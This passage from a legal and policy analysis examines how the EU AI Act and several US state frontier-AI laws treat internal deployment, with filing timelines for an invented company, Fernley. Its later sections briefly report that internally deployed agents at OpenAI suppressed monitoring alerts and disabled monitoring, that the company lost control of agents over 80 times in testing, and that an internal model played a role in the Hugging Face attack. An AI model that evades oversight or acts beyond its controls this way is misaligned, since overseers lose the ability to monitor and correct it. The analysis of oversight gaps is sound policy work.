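Pistillo concludes that deploying a system inside the company can trigger the Act, and that the Act covers models along with the systems built around them. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes his original memorandum, calls the narrower reading of Article 2 unpersuasive for the same reason. Pistillo still treats the whole question of internal use as open.

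Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a Lawfare analysis, also warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they use it only internally. She starts from the Hugging Face attack, in which a model that OpenAI used only internally had the largest confirmed role. Whether the Act covered that model depends on the facts. The attack happened during an evaluation, which Article 2(8) would normally exclude if the model was not yet in service. But the model could already have counted as being on the market if any of the OpenAI staff who used it for research worked in the EU and reached it through an ordinary software tool.

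The contrary view, that internal use doesn't count, rests on the Act's articles. Article 2 doesn't mention putting general-purpose models into service. The Act's definition of these models also excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used *solely* for those activities, but the definition doesn't include that word. A company that used a model only for AI research could therefore argue that it legally had no general-purpose model. One reply is that internal use itself places a model on the market, so the period "before" has already ended, but this assumes that the wider reading is correct.

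Pistillo's best reply to the narrow reading is that the Act could then cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most powerful model. That would be an odd result for a law that treats powerful models as especially risky. He concedes that it might be deliberate, since other commentators have described the duties for models as a "light" version of those for systems.

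The wider reading seems stronger where European staff use a frontier model for work that the company's products depend on. Recital 97 and both of the Commission's accounts of the exception support it in that case. It is much weaker for a research model that never leaves California. The Court of Justice would have to settle the main questions, including how much weight recital 97 carries and which internal processes are "essential".

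The dispute matters less for improved versions of a model that is already on sale. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model's life. If Fernley sells Fernley-2 and then trains a stronger version for its own staff, the stronger version still counts as Fernley-2, which is already on the market. The developer's continuing duties to assess and reduce risk should therefore cover it, regardless of recital 97. The uncertainty is greatest for a model that comes from a new training run and is never sold. Pistillo cites a METR finding that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones, so such models could be the most capable in existence.

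### The notice under Article 52

The first filing depends on training compute, not use. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before training starts, because companies plan large training runs in advance. A developer whose estimate is above the threshold should send the notice within two weeks, possibly before training starts. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep checking throughout the model's life.

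In the notice, the developer gives the amount of computing to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and explains how it estimated the figure. The developer can add arguments that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for example because forecasts show that it will be much weaker than the leading models. Planned safeguards don't count as an argument, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that it doesn't exist. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

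The notice gives the Commission early warning of a model that the developer intends to sell. It is less clear that a developer must give notice of a model it intends to keep for internal use. The Act defines the "provider" of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it and places it on the market, so the answer depends again on whether internal use counts as placing it on the market. The notice also doesn't have to include the date staff will start using the model.

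### The Model Report

The nearest EU equivalent to SB 1047's compliance statement is the Model Report. It comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way to meet their duties under the Act. Signatories give the European AI Office access to the report by the time they place a model on the market. They can have up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks they are acting in good faith, but they must immediately send an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

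The full report is much more detailed than SB 1047's statement. It includes:

- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models
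- how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models

The last two items could reveal a good deal about internal use. A report on a public model might disclose that the developer is using an unreleased model to improve it, even if the developer has filed nothing about the unreleased one. Unlike SB 1047's statement, the Model Report doesn't need a senior officer's signature.

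Signatories also need a safety framework, a plan for managing systemic risk across their models. They must confirm it within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. They must then give the AI Office access to it within five business days.

Suppose that Fernley has signed the code, and that on August 20 it estimates that Fernley-2 will take 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Training starts on September 1, the Dublin office gets the coding agent on March 1, and customers get access on June 1. The dates would be as follows:

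| Filing | If internal use in Dublin counts | If only release counts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | By September 3 | By September 3 |
| Safety framework confirmed | By October 1 | By October 1 |
| Model Report | By March 1 | By June 1 |
| Model Report with the full permitted delay | About March 22 | About June 22 |

Under the wider reading, the AI Office would get the report before SB 1047's March 31 deadline, but under the narrower one, it would not learn of the three months of internal use until they had ended.

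### When the developer has to update the report

Signatories must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously weakened their reasons for accepting the risk. The code's examples include a material change in the model's abilities or in how people use it, access to new tools, and a serious incident or near miss. Moving Fernley-2 from fixing bugs to training its successor could require an update even if the model itself had not changed.

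The developer must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and before release if it is deliberately changing the version that customers use. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access. The code sets no such firm deadline for a change that affects only internal users.

A developer must also update the report on its most capable marketed models every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will market a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one the developer has already shown to be safe. For a model that never leaves the company, this duty also depends on whether internal use counts as placing it on the market.

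The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, only since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before the duties began, so an early placement date would help them for those models. If Fernley had used a model internally in Dublin in July 2025 and first sold it that September, the wider reading would give Fernley almost two extra years to comply.

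## How would a regulator know, and what follows a missed filing?

Anyone can see a public release. When Fernley AI, the invented company, opens Fernley-2 to customers on June 1, it advertises the model, researchers test it and journalists write about it. If no filing has arrived, an official who reads the news can ask why. But when Fernley's engineers start using the model internally on March 1, nobody outside the company sees it, and only the company's own records show the date.

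A release to a single bank under a private contract may stay as secret as internal use, and a public launch doesn't reveal whether the developer used more than 10^26 operations. But a launch can expose an earlier breach. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have noticed on June 1 that he had no compliance statement for Fernley-2 and asked when staff had first used it. Developers sometimes publish that date, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. A breach is harder to detect if the model never leaves the company, because no later event prompts the regulator to ask.

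### Needing information to get information

Kwon and Casper treat this as the third gap in the regulation of internal use and describe a circular problem. Normally, a regulator establishes that a law covers an activity, demands information, and then decides whether the company complied. To establish that the law covers an internal model, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it and what the company does with it. But the regulator may have no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

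Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But officials can't send a request to a company they don't know is covered. A company could break the law unnoticed for years unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

In practice, so few companies can train a frontier model that officials could list most of them from memory, but they are much less likely to know which models each company has. An attorney general may have general powers that don't depend on an AI law. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

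But Bonta had a reason to look, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its servers about eleven weeks earlier. Other states also started from public accounts. A multistate letter to OpenAI on August 4 cited press reports (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). If a company quietly misses a filing about an internal model, there is no victim or news story to prompt a subpoena.

A subpoena may not establish what happened either. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that when Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, he alleged that the true extent of its violations was still unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports.

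### Registers of companies and records of computing power

New York and Illinois make large developers identify themselves through a register, which California doesn't have. From January 1, 2027, a large developer can't develop, release or operate a frontier model in either state without a current registration. Each state will publish a list of registered developers and can charge $1,000 for each day that a registration is missing.

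Officials can learn from registration which developers to question, but not which models to ask about, because the form doesn't name any. New York could require developers to list them. Under the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), the form "shall contain all the information required by the office", and a developer must renew it whenever that information materially changes. If the office asked for a list of models in internal use, each new model would arguably require a new filing.

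A developer could object that models aren't on the act's list of what the form must identify. The office could then rely on its power to consider additional reporting requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill has the same wording about the form, but requires renewal every year instead of every two years.

SB 1047 would have given California a source of information other than the developer. Its final text would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The rule would have applied to clusters that could in theory perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Operators would have had to keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request.

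These records could have shown that a company was probably training a covered model, but not whether its engineers later used the model for real work. A developer that trained in its own data centre would have had no supplier to check it.

### What employees can report

Fernley's engineers know when they started using Fernley-2. SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a suspected breach of section 22603, such as a missed compliance statement. It would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

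SB 53's special protection is narrower and, as Kwon and Casper note, covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of the 300 engineers who write code with Fernley-2 would fall outside it, although they know best when real work began. They might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois's engrossed bill protects a similarly narrow group but expressly preserves other employees' rights under the state's general law. Kwon and Casper find no whistleblower protection in New York's act.

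Even a protected employee has to recognise a problem, understand its legal significance and accept a risk to their career. A missed filing is also hard to notice, because an engineer who started using the model on March 1 probably doesn't know whether a senior officer sent a statement to the Attorney General by March 31. SB 1047 would have helped a little by requiring an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates for the person who raised one. The engineer could have used it to ask whether Fernley had filed.

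### Auditors and outside evaluators

The annual audit was SB 1047's best tool for catching a late statement. The auditor had to check compliance with all of section 22603, with access to unredacted documents, and could have compared the date engineers got access with the filing date. The audit report had to identify any breach, and the developer had to send the Attorney General a redacted copy. But if Fernley missed its March 31 deadline and its audit finished the following January, the Attorney General might not find out for ten months.

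Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this requirement as a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The audit covers the internal-use summaries, so it could reveal a missing one, but Illinois doesn't require a filing at first use that the audit could check for.

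Organisations such as METR examine model behaviour in more depth, but the developer invites them and sets their task, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. They also have no particular reason to check whether the developer filed on time.

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators who are there every day could see a model move from testing into real work, which an annual auditor can only reconstruct afterwards. But their presence would help a regulator only if they could see every unreleased model and contact the authorities without the company's permission. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Those inspectors are in a much stronger position than evaluators who depend on the developer's invitation.

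Anyone who checks a developer from outside also depends on the developer's records. OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of Bonta's complaint. The company would probably still know when it gave staff access to a model, but its record of what the model did next might be incomplete.

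Ziosi and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law that empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. But Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in either that law or New York's, since the offices receive summaries without the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper's description seems closer to how internal-use summaries work, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

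### What a missed filing costs

The state laws set similar maximum fines, and in New York and Illinois only the attorney general can sue for them:

| Law | Maximum fine for a missed filing |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | None, unless the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE, June 2025 text | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
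| RAISE, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The figures for SB 53 and for New York's earlier text come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the National Law Review confirms those in the Illinois act. New York's fines and those in the Illinois engrossed bill apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must still publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, but the section on fines doesn't cover them if they don't.

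With $800 million in annual revenue, Fernley takes in $1 million about every 11 hours. If it missed four quarterly summaries in New York and a court treated each missed filing as a separate violation, the fines could reach $10 million, or 1.25% of its annual revenue.

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines. The limit for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For Fernley-2, which cost $240 million to train, those limits would have been $24 million and $72 million. But these fines would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

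Suppose Fernley filed its compliance statement on April 20, twenty days late, and nothing else went wrong. The delay itself hurt nobody, and if the Attorney General argued that it left a dangerous model unexamined, the threat would come from using the model. The bill separately banned any use that posed an unreasonable risk, so a fine would more naturally apply to that violation than to the late filing.

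The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order Fernley to file, to declare that it had broken the law, and to make it pay the state's legal costs. The bill also allowed damages, but it is hard to see who would have lost money because of a late statement. Its last remedy was "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A court would probably hesitate to invent a fine under those words when the bill set out its fines in such detail.

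Another law might have allowed a fine, since SB 1047 left other laws available. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, and Bonta is using it to seek $2,500 from each defendant for each violation in his case against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, Fernley would have owed $2,500, or $50,000 if a court counted each late day separately. A late statement alone would therefore have led to an order to file, legal costs and perhaps a token fine.

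SB 1047's final list of penalties also has no separate fine for a false compliance statement, although Fortune reported in 2024 that a civil penalty for lying to the government would replace the penalty of perjury.

Kwon and Casper suggest stronger sanctions, including fines that rise with revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models. A regulator could also block a company's releases until the company shows that its internal use complies. Blocking releases would matter greatly to a company that wants to sell its model, but not to one that plans to use it only internally.

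Larger fines do little if nobody detects the violation. If a statement costs $200,000 in staff time and the fine for skipping it is $1 million, a company that cares only about money will file only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Most companies also care about their reputation, so the real threshold is probably lower.

### Would companies avoid the trigger?

A developer could postpone a first-use filing by calling real work "evaluation", which would also postpone SB 1047's duties to assess the model and put safeguards in place. But the company would have to use the same label in emails and internal documents, which a court could later read, and any employee doing the work could contradict it.

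A developer can avoid publishing a transparency report by keeping its model internal, but it then gives up the revenue from selling the model. Filing a vague summary costs less and is safer, because SB 53 doesn't list what an internal-use summary must contain. A developer could send two uninformative pages and still claim to have complied.

There is very little evidence on whether companies do any of this. SB 1047 never took effect, and New York's first-use trigger was in force for about a week at most, so companies have had almost no opportunity to evade such a rule. OpenAI's long "internal evaluation" of its mathematics model and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are not evidence of avoidance, because there was no first-use filing to avoid, although both would have been convenient under SB 1047.

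The closest case under SB 53 concerns a safety framework, not a missing filing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said that the framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

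OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not shown this in tests. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

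The accusation remains unproven, but the dispute shows how vague wording can protect a company. A violation is hard to prove if the developer writes the rule and can later explain what it meant. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to resolve ambiguities before a release, as the Midas Project argued OpenAI should have done.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't appear to be about a missed filing. The heading of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, though an unfair competition claim can also rest on a breach of another law. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. No court has ruled on these claims.

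According to the complaint, as reported by International Business Times UK, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An authority can therefore learn a great deal from a company once it has a reason to ask. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the fines would total only $400,000. The state is also seeking an injunction and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more.

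### Keeping filings confidential

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Kwon and Casper accept that models, and the methods for building and testing them, are valuable trade secrets that could reach competitors through a leak, a security breach or a public records request. Filings can also help attackers. Fernley's compliance statement reveals that testers got past its biology filter, and a full description of their method would help others do the same. Companies may also write more frankly about their weaknesses if the public can't read the filing.

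The state laws already provide some protection for secrets. New York's office must restrict internal-use summaries to authorised staff, and a summary stays exempt from public records requests even if the office passes it to another agency. The Illinois engrossed bill lets a developer make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes, but these restrictions make an auditor's conclusions harder for anyone else to check.

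States can also share filings with each other without publishing them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulation. An Illinois official could then notice if a company had reported an internal model to New York but left it out of its Illinois summary.

Because internal-use summaries are confidential, outsiders can't help with enforcement. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its report on GPT-5.3-Codex because both were public. Watchdogs can't do that with an internal-use summary, or even find out whether a company sent one, so a missed summary could go unnoticed outside the office that was supposed to receive it.

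A state could solve part of this problem by publishing each filing's date and the developer's name while keeping the contents secret. This would take little extra work in New York and Illinois, which will publish lists of registered developers anyway. Competitors might infer from the date of a first-use filing that a company has a new model, but the state could wait three months before publishing it. Fernley's engineers, who know they started using Fernley-2 on March 1, could then check whether the company had filed by March 31 and report the company if it hadn't.
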